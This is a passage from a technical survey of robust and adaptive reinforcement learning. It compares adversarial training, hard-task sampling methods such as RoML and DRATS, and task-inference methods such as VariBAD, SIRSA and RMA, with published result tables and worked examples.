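When the actual shift is 0.1, this factor is about 0.17 for a policy trained for 0.2 and about 4.2, or 25 times as large, for one trained for 0.8. Training several policies with closely spaced widths therefore limits the penalty, because one of them will be near the right width.

The experiments covered four simulated robot problems, including a four-legged robot searching for a goal and a robot arm pushing a block to an unknown target. The method matched or outperformed three standard adaptation methods, and its advantage grew as the test tasks differed more from the training tasks. Choosing the width of the task range at test time also worked better than fixing a medium or large width in advance. The policy trained for the widest range did poorly when the test tasks were similar to the training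 tasks.

This selection used 250 rounds of test tasks, each with several episodes. The other methods had the same number of rounds for further training, so the comparison was fair, but many real systems could not run so many trials. A car cannot test policies of different widths at a junction if a bad choice causes a crash. The selection rule is also based only on average return. If one task in a hundred is disastrous, there is about an 8 per cent chance that it never appears in 250 rounds, and the selected policy may then be too narrow to handle it.

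## Training on the hardest tasks without losing stability

When training tasks are drawn at random from the range the designer has chosen, the agent can spend much of its practice on tasks it already handles well. Concentrating practice on the hardest tasks avoids this waste, but it can make the agent overcautious or stop it from learning at all.

### An agent against an adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), or RARL for short, treats errors in a simulator as extra forces on the robot. A second learning agent, the adversary, chooses those forces. Each round of training has three steps:

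1. The agent and the adversary run some episodes together, one controlling the robot and the other pushing it.
2. A reinforcement learning update changes the agent's policy to raise the return.
3. Another update changes the adversary's policy to lower it.

The adversary's job is to find hard examples, so that the agent practises on the episodes where it does worst. But the result is not reliably a more robust agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Task Sequence*, compared several methods on three simulated robots under changed test conditions:

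| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 1,789 | 4,768 | 2,609 |
| RARL | 1,332 | 3,877 | 2,808 |
| Domain randomization | 1,681 | 4,579 | 2,995 |
| Li and colleagues | 2,190 | 5,061 | 3,414 |

RARL did worse than ordinary training on two of the three robots. The Hopper scores vary too much for a firm conclusion, with standard deviations of about 1,000, but the gap on HalfCheetah is large. The RARL-trained HalfCheetah also scored lower than the ordinary one when an adversary disturbed it (4,249 against 4,541), even though RARL had trained it for that situation.

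The method in the last row maximises average return and moves from easy tasks to hard ones. It favours tasks where the agent's return has recently risen most, and drops any where the return is far above or below the agent's current average. Its agent also sees the previous state and action, from which it can infer something about the task, so the order of the tasks may not explain the whole improvement.

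### How the training loop breaks down

One difficulty is that the hardest task changes as the agent learns, so the agent and the adversary choosing its tasks each adapt to what the other was doing earlier. A walking robot might do worst with a heavy body at first. After it practises with heavy bodies, its gait may suit light ones less well, so the adversary switches to light bodies and the robot starts to lose what it has just learned.

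*Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. If the robot falls immediately whatever it does, every action earns the same return, so the agent can't tell which actions are better. The mouse had the same problem in the mazes where the cheese was walled off.

Even two evenly matched players can fail to settle. Suppose an agent chooses how far to lean to the right, $\theta$, an adversary chooses the strength of a wind from the right, $\psi$, and the return is $\theta\psi$. The agent gains by leaning into the wind, and the adversary gains by turning the wind against it. The only stable outcome is no lean and no wind. But if both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same moment, the updates are

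$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.1\,\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - 0.1\,\theta.$$

When the agent leans one way, the wind turns, the agent then leans the other way, and the swings grow. After 100 updates, the agent and the wind are about 64 per cent further from the stable outcome than at the start. Smaller steps slow this growth but do not reverse it.

### Instability in a linear system

Neural networks are not the only cause of instability. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in 2020 that RARL can be unstable and struggle to converge even in linear-quadratic control, a classical problem where the next state is a linear function of the current state, the control and the disturbance, and the costs are quadratic. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic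 Control* (2022) splits the disturbance into random noise and an adversarial part of limited strength. The problem becomes the ordinary linear-quadratic regulator when there is only noise, and $H_\infty$ control, the classical theory of worst-case disturbances, when there is only the adversarial part.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Let $x$ be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, $u$ its steering correction and $w$ a crosswind that the adversary controls:

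$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \sum_t \big(x_t^2 + u_t^2 - 4w_t^2\big).$$

The agent minimises the cost and the adversary maximises it, with a penalty of $4w^2$ for each push. Suppose that at each step the agent corrects a fraction $k$ of the deviation and the adversary pushes by a fraction $l$ in the opposite direction. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $1-k+l$.

An agent that starts with $k = 0.2$ is stable in still air, where the total cost of a deviation of 1 is 2.9. The cost rises to 5.3 when the adversary reaches $l = 0.1$ and to 45 at $l = 0.19$. At $l = 0.2$ the deviation never shrinks, so the cost is infinite. An adversary that follows its gradient moves $l$ directly toward 0.2 and may get there before the agent has learned to steer harder.

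If the agent had first trained in still air, it would have learned the best policy for still air, with $k$ about 0.62. The adversary could not then drive the cost to infinity, because the penalty for a wind strong enough to cancel the steering would exceed the adversary's gain. Training first without the adversary is therefore safer in this example, but it isn't always enough. If the penalty for wind were $3w^2$, the still-air policy's worst-case cost would be infinite, while a policy with $k = 0.8$ would keep it finite.

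### Restraining the adversary

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, change both the update rule and the adversary's goal. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. They argue that this fits robust training better than simultaneous play because the designer fixes the agent's policy before deploying it. With neural networks, the order of moves can change the solution.

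An ordinary gradient step treats the adversary as fixed. The Stackelberg step also accounts for how the adversary will react:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \psi}.$$

Here $J$ is the agent's return, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the two policies, and $\psi^*$ is the adversary's best reply to $\theta$. The second term accounts for how the adversary's reply changes with the agent's policy. For example, if the agent starts to lean right, the wind will turn. Computing this term requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a network with 10,000 parameters has 100 million of them.

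The new goal stops the adversary from profiting from hopeless tasks. Let $J^*$ be the best possible return in the adversary's task, which a third agent estimates by training on that task alone. The adversary maximises

$$-\kappa J + (1-\kappa)J^* \;=\; (1-\kappa)(J^* - J) + (2\kappa - 1)(-J),$$

where the designer chooses $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The right-hand side separates regret from low return. At $\kappa = 1$ only low return counts, as in RARL, and at $\kappa = 0.5$ only regret counts. Anything above 0.5 also pays the adversary for tasks in which every policy does badly.

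At the junction, a small change in $\kappa$ can change which vehicle the adversary sends. If the car edges forward and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the adversary scores 1 for sending a courteous driver, 1 for an aggressive one and 0 for the lorry with failed brakes. If $\kappa$ is 0.6, the scores are −0.8, 1 and 20, so it would always send the lorry.

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on merging onto a motorway, with an adversary controlling how aggressively another car drove. When the adversary simply minimised the agent's return, the adversary learned to block the lane before the agent could merge, within about 20 iterations. The agent learned nothing useful and drove into the end of the ramp. With the Stackelberg method at $\kappa = 0.5$, the agent learned to merge and then move immediately to the far lane, away from the other car. It also scored well above the other agents at levels of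 aggression not used in training.

In the second test, the agent had to land a simulated spacecraft while the adversary delayed its commands by up to ten steps. No method worked well with delays of more than four steps, but the Stackelberg agents did best at delays of zero to three. Setting $\kappa$ to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, while 0.6 and 1 made the agent too cautious and 0 left it fragile. Training with the same goal at $\kappa = 0.5$ but ordinary gradient updates was less stable and gave more varied results, so restraining the adversary was not enough by itself. The tests covered only two small problems, with five training runs per method.

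### Why tail-average training wastes data

Training on the tail average also avoids focusing on one task, because the agent practises on the worst fraction α of tasks instead of the single worst. But the usual way of doing this has its own problems.

Most of the methods in question learn by policy gradient. The program runs $N$ episodes and adjusts the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{actions in episode } i),$$

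where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and $b$ is a baseline. Actions become more likely if they led to returns above the baseline and less likely if they led to returns below it. In modern algorithms the baseline usually comes from a critic, a network that predicts the return. A good critic makes the updates much less noisy, and when the goal is the average return, even a bad one does not push them in the wrong direction on average.

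The standard method for maximising the tail average over episodes keeps only the αN lowest-return episodes of every N. At α = 0.05, it discards 19 episodes in 20, which raises the variance of the updates about 20-fold. Keeping only the tail also makes the choice of baseline critical because, as *Train Hard, Fight Easy* explains, the update is correct only if the baseline is the return at the upper edge of the tail.

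Suppose a car can drive fast or slowly, and the worst 10 per cent of episodes all come from driving fast, with returns spread evenly between −10 and 0. The update should discourage driving fast, because doing it more often would produce more of these episodes. If the baseline is 0, the return at the edge of the tail, driving fast gets an average weight of −5 and is discouraged. If the baseline is instead a learned critic's prediction of −8, the average weight is +3, and the car learns to drive fast more often because its bad episodes were, on average, less bad than predicted.

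### Why a tail of tasks removes the bias

The bias disappears when the tail consists of tasks. A car can change how often it drives fast, but not how often it rains. If rain is in the tail, training keeps all the episodes in the rain, including the good ones, so careful driving gets credit for its successes. The baseline then cancels. Writing $P_m(R)$ for the probability of return $R$ in task $m$,

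$$\sum_R (R-b)\,\nabla P_m(R) = \sum_R R\,\nabla P_m(R) - b\,\nabla \sum_R P_m(R) = \sum_R R\,\nabla P_m(R).$$

The term with $b$ vanishes because the probabilities always add up to 1. Tasks enter and leave the tail as the agent improves, but those entering have the same average return at that moment as those they replace, so the exchange does not affect the gradient.

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* proves this for any baseline that does not depend on the policy's parameters, provided that returns vary continuously and the tasks in the tail are known. In the paper's experiments, the naive version of the method scored each task by a single run of a few episodes. It therefore selected unlucky runs as well as hard tasks, which may have reintroduced some of the bias.

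### Oversampling hard tasks

The paper's main method, RoML, avoids discarding episodes by drawing more hard tasks in the first place. The designer describes the task distribution by a few adjustable parameters, and the program shifts them with a technique called the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the current, shifted distribution, plus some from the original one so that easy tasks do not disappear.
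2. Run the agent on them and train on every episode.
3. Estimate the return at the edge of the α-tail under the original distribution. Tasks that the shifted distribution draws too often count for less in this estimate.
4. Take the tasks below that edge, or the worst fifth of the batch if that includes more, and move the sampling distribution towards them.

If the sampler found the tail exactly, the agent would learn from up to 1/α times as much useful data. In practice, the shape of the sampling distribution limits which tasks the sampler can find. For example, a distribution with one peak cannot concentrate on very light and very heavy robots at once, even if both are hard. The designer also needs some control over the agent's practice tasks, which is easy to get in a simulator.

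In the first test, an agent could cross a chasm by a short bridge or take a longer way round. Rain made the bridge slippery, and the agent could not see how hard it was raining. An agent trained with VariBAD, a method for learning to infer the task from experience, used the bridge and occasionally fell. With RoML added at α = 0.01, the agent took the long way. Its tail average was higher, its overall average stayed competitive, and it learned much faster than with the naive method. Once the agent avoided the bridge, rain no longer affected its return, and the sampler drifted back towards the original distribution.

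The larger tests used three simulated robots with different masses, shapes, damping or goals. These are some of the results over 30 training runs and 1,000 test tasks. PEARL is another method for inferring the task.

| Test | Training | Worst 5% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, varying mass | VariBAD | 1,072 | 1,558 |
| | VariBAD, naive tail training | 38 | 113 |
| | PAIRED | 438 | 662 |
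| | VariBAD with RoML | 1,259 | 1,581 |
| Humanoid, varying mass | VariBAD | 1,283 | 1,645 |
| | VariBAD with RoML | 1,378 | 1,580 |
| HalfCheetah, varying body | PEARL | 800 | 1,655 |
| | PEARL with RoML | 808 | 1,437 |

Naive tail training failed in all the HalfCheetah tests, even when it ran for much longer, so wasted data cannot be the only cause. The paper suggests that the small number of episodes left in each batch may explain the failure. The low score for PAIRED, the regret-based method with a protagonist and an antagonist, is weak evidence about regret as an objective, because PAIRED ran with settings chosen for its original experiments and had no special means of adapting to hidden tasks.

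RoML raised the tail average in all 18 comparisons and the overall average in five. Some of the gains were tiny. In one HalfCheetah test with ten varying properties, the tail average rose from 1,140 to 1,141, with standard deviations of about 30 between runs. In the comparison shown in the last two rows of the table, the tail average rose by 8 points, but the overall average fell by 218.

The sampler also has to keep adapting as the agent learns. In one test, the program picked the five worst of the first 100 tasks and then trained only on those. On HalfCheetah with varying bodies, this gave a tail average of 839, hardly better than the 835 without tail training, while RoML reached 935. In two of the tests with ten varying properties, the fixed list did clearly worse than ordinary training.

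### Predicting which tasks are hard

RoML has to run the agent on tasks to find out how hard they are. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes MPTS, a method from 2025 that uses a small network to predict difficulty instead. At each step, MPTS draws more candidate tasks than the agent can practise on. The network predicts how badly the agent would do on each one from the agent's past results and a description of the task, such as the robot's mass. The agent then trains on the candidates with the highest combination of predicted difficulty and uncertainty, and the new results improve the network.

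These predictions require no extra episodes, whereas a method that tested twice as many tasks as it needed and kept the harder half took 35 per cent longer than ordinary training on one walking task. The predictions only need to put the tasks in roughly the right order. On a spacecraft-landing problem where engine strength varied, their correlation with the true results peaked above 0.6, then later fell and settled near 0.3, probably because training had evened out the differences between tasks.

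A larger pool of candidates should bring the agent closer to worst-case training. If it practises on one candidate in 64, it sees roughly the worst 1.6 per cent of tasks. However, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast and Robust* that MPTS could collapse when the pool was only eight times the size of the training batch. They explain this by proving that, when difficulty has a single peak, all the selected tasks crowd around that peak as the pool grows. The agent then practises almost the same task repeatedly and neglects the others.

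Their method, PDTS, scores whole batches instead of single tasks and adds a bonus for batches whose tasks differ. It also replaces the separate uncertainty score with a single random draw from the network's predictions. This let them use pools 64 times the batch size. The following scores are averages over the worst 5 per cent of tasks, with standard errors over seven runs. All four methods build on PEARL.

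| Test | PEARL | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, varying body | 847 ± 42 | 855 ± 35 | 945 ± 26 | 993 ± 26 |
| HalfCheetah, varying mass | 1,118 ± 51 | 1,197 ± 59 | 1,209 ± 45 | 1,296 ± 41 |

PDTS clearly improves on PEARL, but its lead over MPTS is less certain. PDTS leads MPTS by 48 points in the first test and 87 in the second, with standard errors of about 37 and 61. RoML scores 8 points higher than PEARL with varying bodies, the same gain as in its own paper.

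The prediction network has another weakness, which Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, try to correct. It learns how hard tasks were for the agent before the latest update, but the program uses its predictions to choose tasks for the agent after that update. In the meantime, two tasks may have swapped places. A larger batch of data would not remove this error, because its size depends on how much the policy changes in one step. Wen and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the next round's results from the current round's, reusing data from the last three rounds. These are their scores for the worst 10 per cent of tasks, with standard errors over ten runs:

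| Training | HalfCheetah speed | Walker speed | Reaching a target | Spacecraft | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | −210 ± 8 | −34 ± 21 | −31 ± 5 | 186 ± 30 | 70 ± 1 |
| Harder half of tested tasks | −196 ± 8 | −26 ± 15 | −27 ± 6 | 97 ± 37 | 73 ± 1 |
| MPTS | −184 ± 8 | −28 ± 19 | −33 ± 8 | 252 ± 4 | 76 ± 1 |
| Wen and colleagues | −180 ± 6 | −2 ± 7 | −28 ± 4 | 266 ± 2 | 78 ± 1 |

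Keeping only the harder half of the tasks seems to have hurt performance on the spacecraft, where even the tail score fell well below that of random training. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect and explain that selecting the worst cases does harm when many of them are unsolvable, as spacecraft with very weak engines would be here. MPTS partly avoids this by also favouring tasks for which its predictions are uncertain.

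MPTS also does less well in the table than in its own paper. Wang and colleagues report that, in all their tests of agents that adapt to a task, MPTS beat random training by more than 20 per cent on the worst tenth of tasks. In the newer runs, the gain is about 12 per cent for HalfCheetah and 18 per cent for the walker, and MPTS does slightly worse than random training at reaching a target. Percentage gains mean little when scores are negative, and the walker's gain of 6 points is far smaller than its standard error.

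### Practising what is furthest from its target

A low return does not always mean that a task needs more practice, since some tasks simply offer less reward. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, measure the distance from a target instead. Their method, DRATS, gives each task a target return $J_i^{\text{ref}}$ and computes the gap $g_i = \max(J_i^{\text{ref}} - J_i,\, 0)$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then moves the probability of practising task $i$ towards

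$$q_i = \frac{e^{\eta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta g_j}}.$$

With gaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and η = 2, the three tasks get about 61, 27 and 12 per cent of the practice. A higher η gives an even larger share to the task with the largest gap. The program also sets a minimum probability for every task, so that it can keep measuring the gaps and the agent does not forget what it has learned.

Unlike the other agents in this section, the DRATS agent is told its task through a label in its input, so its results show how well the sampling works when the agent does not have to infer its task. In a test with six simulated robots, DRATS was the only method that learned to control both the four-legged Ant and the humanoid. It gave the Ant 40 to 70 per cent of the practice for the first 50 million steps. The other methods gave the Ant about 30 per cent for most of training and made no progress with it.

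DRATS also had the highest average return on two sets of robot-arm tasks, one with 10 tasks and one with 50, mainly because it did better on the hard ones. A rival method that prioritises the tasks with the lowest returns did badly on both sets. It switched abruptly to other tasks whenever one counted as solved, and the agent forgot the solved task and had to relearn it. In a separate comparison, drawing hard tasks more often worked better than drawing all tasks equally often and giving the hard ones more weight in the update.

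The weak point of DRATS is its target return, usually the highest return seen so far, which is too low if the agent is stuck. On the robot-arm tasks, Corrado and colleagues start with the highest conceivable return and switch to the observed maximum once the agent succeeds more than half the time. An impossible task would never reach that point, so its gap would stay large and the agent would keep practicing it. If the agent weren't told its task, unavoidable regret could cause the same problem. For example, the gap would never close at the fork where one lane is a dead end.

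### Choosing prompts for language models

Similar methods are starting to be used to train language models, where each prompt can count as a task. Corrado and colleagues know of only two earlier studies of distributionally robust reinforcement learning across tasks, by Mandal and colleagues in 2025 and Panaganti and colleagues in 2026, and both concern language models. Wen and colleagues also tried their difficulty predictor on a language model with four billion parameters, which had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They selected prompts the model was likely to solve about half the time, rather than the hardest ones. Using these instead of random prompts raised accuracy from 73.8 to 75.1 per cent on the standard test and from 51.1 to 55.7 per cent on a harder version.

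## Letting the agent infer its task while it acts

Practice on hard tasks prepares an agent for many possibilities, but an agent that learns nothing during the episode has to stay cautious about all of them until the end. The main alternative is to narrow the possibilities as evidence comes in. The drone, for example, could judge its motors by how it responded to earlier commands.

### Acting on an estimate, a sample or the whole belief

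An agent can use its belief about the task in three ways:

- Point estimate: the agent picks one task, such as the most likely, and acts as if it were certain.
- Posterior sampling: the agent draws a task at random from its belief, follows the best policy for that task for a while, then draws again.
- Bayes-adaptive: the agent weighs all the tasks by their probability and accounts for how each action will change its belief.

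At the junction where one driver in ten is aggressive, a car that acts on the most likely task goes at once and averages 4 points. A car that samples a task goes nine times in ten, waits otherwise, and averages 3.7. A Bayes-adaptive car edges forward and averages 7.1. The first two cars never edge forward, because going is best against a courteous driver and waiting is best against an aggressive one. Edging forward helps only when the car doesn't know which driver it faces and can react to what it learns.

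The Bayes-adaptive approach treats the belief $b$ as part of the state and solves

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \sum_m b(m)\, \mathbb{E}_m\big[\, r + \gamma\, V(s', b') \,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_m$ is the average over the next reward and state in task $m$, and $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen them. An action that separates the tasks leads to a more definite $b'$, from which the agent can choose better. The formula therefore counts the value of information without a separate bonus for exploring. It also limits exploration to what pays off in the time left, so an agent on its last step does not explore at all. A common shortcut, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes, is to plan with the belief held fixed, replacing $b'$ with $b$. This makes the computation much easier, but the plan then ignores what the agent will learn.

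Even a perfect Bayes-adaptive agent usually earns less reward than one that knows its task. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because the agent has to explore first. At the junction, a car told the driver's type would average 9.1 points, 2 more than a car that isn't told.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) compared these strategies in a small grid where an agent had to find a hidden goal, which stayed in the same place for six episodes of 15 steps each. The Bayes-optimal agent searched the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode onwards it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. An agent using posterior sampling needed six episodes to do as well, because it walked straight to one guess after another and often crossed cells it had already ruled out.

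Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is feasible only for very small problems. VariBAD, the method that Zintgraf and colleagues propose, learns an approximation with three neural networks:

1. The first reads the history so far and outputs a belief, in the form of a mean and a spread for a short list of numbers that describe the task.
2. The second, which is needed only during training, uses those numbers to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode, including the part still to come. This forces the numbers to carry information about the task.
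3. The third is the policy. It receives the current state and the belief, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the grid search, VariBAD matched the informed agent from the third episode onward. It does not need training tasks labeled with their true parameters. However, according to *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025), approximate inference of this kind often fails to learn clearly different descriptions for different tasks, and the policy depends on those descriptions. *VariBASed* (2026) adds planning to the learned beliefs.

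### Tasks that the agent cannot tell apart

Inference can narrow the possibilities only if the tasks produce different evidence. Xie and colleagues call a task $c$ non-identifiable under a policy $\pi$ if some other task $c'$ gives every history $h$ the same probability:

$$P^{c,\pi}(h) = P^{c',\pi}(h).$$

Whether an agent can tell two tasks apart depends on its policy. A robot may need only one push to learn a box's weight. If its policy never touches the box, more data doesn't help, because the evidence always fits a light box and a heavy one equally well.

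Whether this matters depends on how harmful a mistake is, which Xie and colleagues measure by the return the agent loses in task $c$ if it follows the best policy for an indistinguishable task $c'$. In the invented peg example, the agent loses 30 points if it mistakes a large peg for a small one and 10 if it makes the opposite mistake.

One test compared the two situations using a simulated point mass that had to pass a round obstacle as closely as possible without touching it. In one version only the obstacle's size was hidden from the agent, and in the other only the point's speed. The agent could work out the speed after a single step, but it could learn the obstacle's size only by hitting it. Robust training had the better worst case when the size was hidden, and identification did when the speed was hidden. The identifying agent tended to cut the corner and hit the obstacle, while the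 robust agent steered around the largest possible obstacle even when the real one was small.

### Combining identification with caution

The same 2022 paper is still the clearest controlled comparison of identification, robust training and a combination of the two. The combined method, SIRSA, works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent receives an uncertainty set, which consists of a centre and a width for the unknown parameters.
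2. Four neural networks each estimate the parameters from this set and the agent's recent experience. The mean of their estimates becomes the new centre and their standard deviation the new width. The agent repeats this at every step, starting from the latest set.
3. The policy chooses an action from the current state and the current set.
4. During training, the program draws 50 parameter values from the set, and a critic that receives these values predicts the return for each. The program then adjusts the policy to raise the average of the lowest fraction α of the predictions.

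The agent can therefore become less cautious about what it has learned and stay cautious about the rest. But the width in step 2 measures how much the networks disagree, which may be less than the real uncertainty. If nothing reveals the peg's size, four well-trained networks may all predict the average size, and the set will shrink around that average even though the agent has no evidence that it is correct.

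Xie and colleagues compared SIRSA with these alternatives:

- EPOpt trains a memoryless policy on the worst fraction α of episodes from the whole parameter range.
- WCPG also covers the whole range, but estimates the tail average from the predicted mean and variance of the return.
- Set-EPOpt and Set-WCPG also tell the policy the initial uncertainty set.
- Identification alone is SIRSA with average return in place of the tail average.
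- The ensemble combines the actions that a policy would take in five tasks drawn from the initial set.
- The oracle policy receives the true parameters.

The tests used 20 new uncertainty sets, 50 tasks from each set, and ten training runs per method. Each cell gives the minimum return over the 50 tasks, followed by the mean return. The Minitaur is a four-legged robot.

| Method | Point mass | Minitaur | Half-Cheetah | Peg insertion |
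|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 36.8 / 41.7 | 178 / 213 | 3,988 / 4,714 | 45.2 / 92.9 |
| Identification alone | 37.6 / 41.5 | 174 / 212 | 3,774 / 4,393 | 73.7 / 101.3 |
| EPOpt | 36.3 / 40.5 | 172 / 200 | 2,272 / 2,717 | 43.2 / 75.1 |
| Set-EPOpt | 37.1 / 40.7 | 183 / 217 | 3,806 / 4,477 | 70.6 / 96.9 |
| WCPG | 34.8 / 39.3 | 166 / 194 | 3,747 / 4,305 | 33.8 / 63.2 |
| Set-WCPG | 34.7 / 39.0 | 175 / 207 | 3,871 / 4,433 | 68.3 / 92.0 |
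| SIRSA | 37.9 / 41.7 | 188 / 214 | 4,146 / 4,872 | 83.4 / 109.5 |
| Oracle | 38.6 / 42.6 | 172 / 208 | 4,246 / 4,851 | 78.2 / 122.0 |

(The peg scores must use a different scale from the reward of 1 per step that the paper describes, since an episode has only 50 steps.)

In all four problems, SIRSA has the highest minimum of the methods that are not told the task. Its lead over EPOpt on Half-Cheetah is far larger than chance would explain. Its lead over identification alone is less certain, at 372 points on Half-Cheetah (standard error about 340) and 9.7 on peg insertion (standard error about 6). SIRSA also had an advantage in that comparison, because Xie and colleagues ran each risk-sensitive method at four values of α and reported the best, while identification alone has no α to adjust. The Minitaur results are little evidence about inference, because even the oracle did no better than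 the other methods.

### Why more pessimism can lower the worst case

The paper's appendix gives the results for each α, which change how the Half-Cheetah scores should be read. The reported scores for both EPOpt and SIRSA come from α = 1, which is the plain average. EPOpt's poor result is therefore a failure of training across the whole range without inference, and SIRSA's success there doesn't come from a tail average. These are the minimum returns at each level, with Half-Cheetah scores rounded to the nearest hundred:

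| α | Set-EPOpt, Half-Cheetah | SIRSA, Half-Cheetah | Set-EPOpt, peg | SIRSA, peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,100 | 3,700 | 22 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 4,100 | 58 | 83 |
| 0.75 | 3,200 | 3,600 | 71 | 76 |
| 1 | 3,800 | 4,100 | 67 | 74 |

Putting more emphasis on bad cases during training steadily lowered Set-EPOpt's worst return on Half-Cheetah. EPOpt did even worse on peg insertion, scoring zero at α = 0.25. SIRSA benefited from a lower α only on peg insertion, where the agent faced an unknown that could badly hurt its return and that it could not identify in time.

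The contrast was sharper when Xie and colleagues tested the methods on Half-Cheetah with the widest possible uncertainty set, the set EPOpt trains for. EPOpt scored 1,516, identification alone 3,608 and SIRSA 4,281. The paper gives one return per method without saying whether it is the minimum or the mean, so these figures alone do not establish that EPOpt's worst case was lower.

One reason a robust policy can have a poor worst case is that it has no memory. Suppose that a deviation $x$ doubles at every step, and that the agent's push $u$ acts in an unknown direction:

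$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad b = 1 \text{ or } -1.$$

A memoryless controller that pushes in proportion to the deviation, $u = -kx$, keeps the first system stable only if $k$ is between 1 and 3, and the second only if $k$ is between −3 and −1. No value of $k$ works for both, so the deviation grows without limit in at least one of them. An agent with memory can push by $-2x$ and check whether the deviation vanishes. If it does not, the agent pushes the other way at the next step and removes it. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of linear systems in which no memoryless linear controller can stabilise every system, but one that uses a short stretch of past observations can.

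EPOpt's lack of memory doesn't fully explain its low score. WCPG also has no memory and trains on the whole range, yet it scored 3,598 on the widest set, more than twice as much as EPOpt. The way the comparison implemented EPOpt probably also lowered its score. It drew experience from a replay buffer, a store of past episodes, and kept only what came from the episodes with the lowest returns. The buffer also holds episodes from earlier, less skilled versions of the policy. A low α would then select old mistakes as well as hard tasks, and the agent would keep learning from situations that a competent policy rarely reaches.

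The original version worked better. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, ran the current policy in 240 freshly drawn tasks per round and trained on the worst episodes of that batch. They found that a small α from the start made learning unstable, because it punished failures before the agent had discovered what worked. They therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and the tail for the next 100. These are the results for a simulated one-legged hopper on a grid of test tasks:

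| α | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

At α = 0.1, the hopper's mean return fell by 5 per cent, while its 10th-percentile return more than doubled. Lowering α to 0.05 reduced the mean further and hardly raised the 5th percentile. Tail training can therefore provide the intended protection, so the failures in the later comparison are not evidence against the objective itself.

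EPOpt also had an inference stage, which the later comparison left out. After each episode on the real task, the program updated its distribution over the task's parameters and retrained the policy in simulation. In a test where the initial distribution was far from the true parameters, the hopper needed five real episodes to learn to move forward without falling. Because this kind of inference happens between episodes, it helps only if the agent gets several attempts.

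### Changing tasks and wrong starting information

Xie and colleagues also tested Half-Cheetah with parameters that changed every 50 steps within the initial uncertainty set. SIRSA scored 4,913, the ensemble 4,698, Set-EPOpt 4,336 and identification alone 4,277. The oracle, which was given the parameters, scored only 4,580. A perfectly trained policy with the same information would do at least as well as SIRSA on average, so this oracle's score is not a reliable upper limit.

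In another test, the true parameters lay outside the initial set by 25 to 100 per cent of its width parameter. SIRSA and identification alone lost performance more slowly than the robust methods and the ensemble, because their networks could move the estimate beyond the initial set.

These results required a lot of information during training. In the three robot problems, training used 800 tasks with known parameters, which is practical in a simulator but rarely elsewhere. Inference was also unusually simple in these experiments. The agent could identify some parameters in one step and could not identify others without making a serious mistake. None of the problems required the agent to plan a series of experiments, so they do not test whether it would seek out useful evidence.

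### Rapid adaptation on legged robots

Walking robots provide the best-known practical use of inference within an episode. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation, trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot in two stages:

1. In simulation, one network compresses 17 facts about the task, including payload, friction and motor strength, into eight numbers. The walking policy receives these numbers with the current state, and reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
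2. A second network learns to predict the same eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. It trains while its own predictions control the robot, so that it also learns from the stumbles that its errors cause.

On the real robot, the second network updates its prediction 10 times a second, and the walking policy acts 100 times a second. The prediction is a point estimate, which the policy uses as if it were certain. This works well here because ordinary walking provides much of the information the robot needs.

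Kumar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, with parameter ranges slightly wider than in training and new parameters about once a second:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization without inference | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical parameters directly | 56.5% |
| RMA with the prediction network switched off | 52.1% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Policy told the true parameters | 76.2% |

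RMA closed about four fifths of the gap between a policy without inference and one that knew the task. Estimating the physical parameters directly did worse than making no estimate, probably in part because different parameters can have the same effect on motion. RMA partly avoids this problem because its eight numbers only have to lead to the right action.

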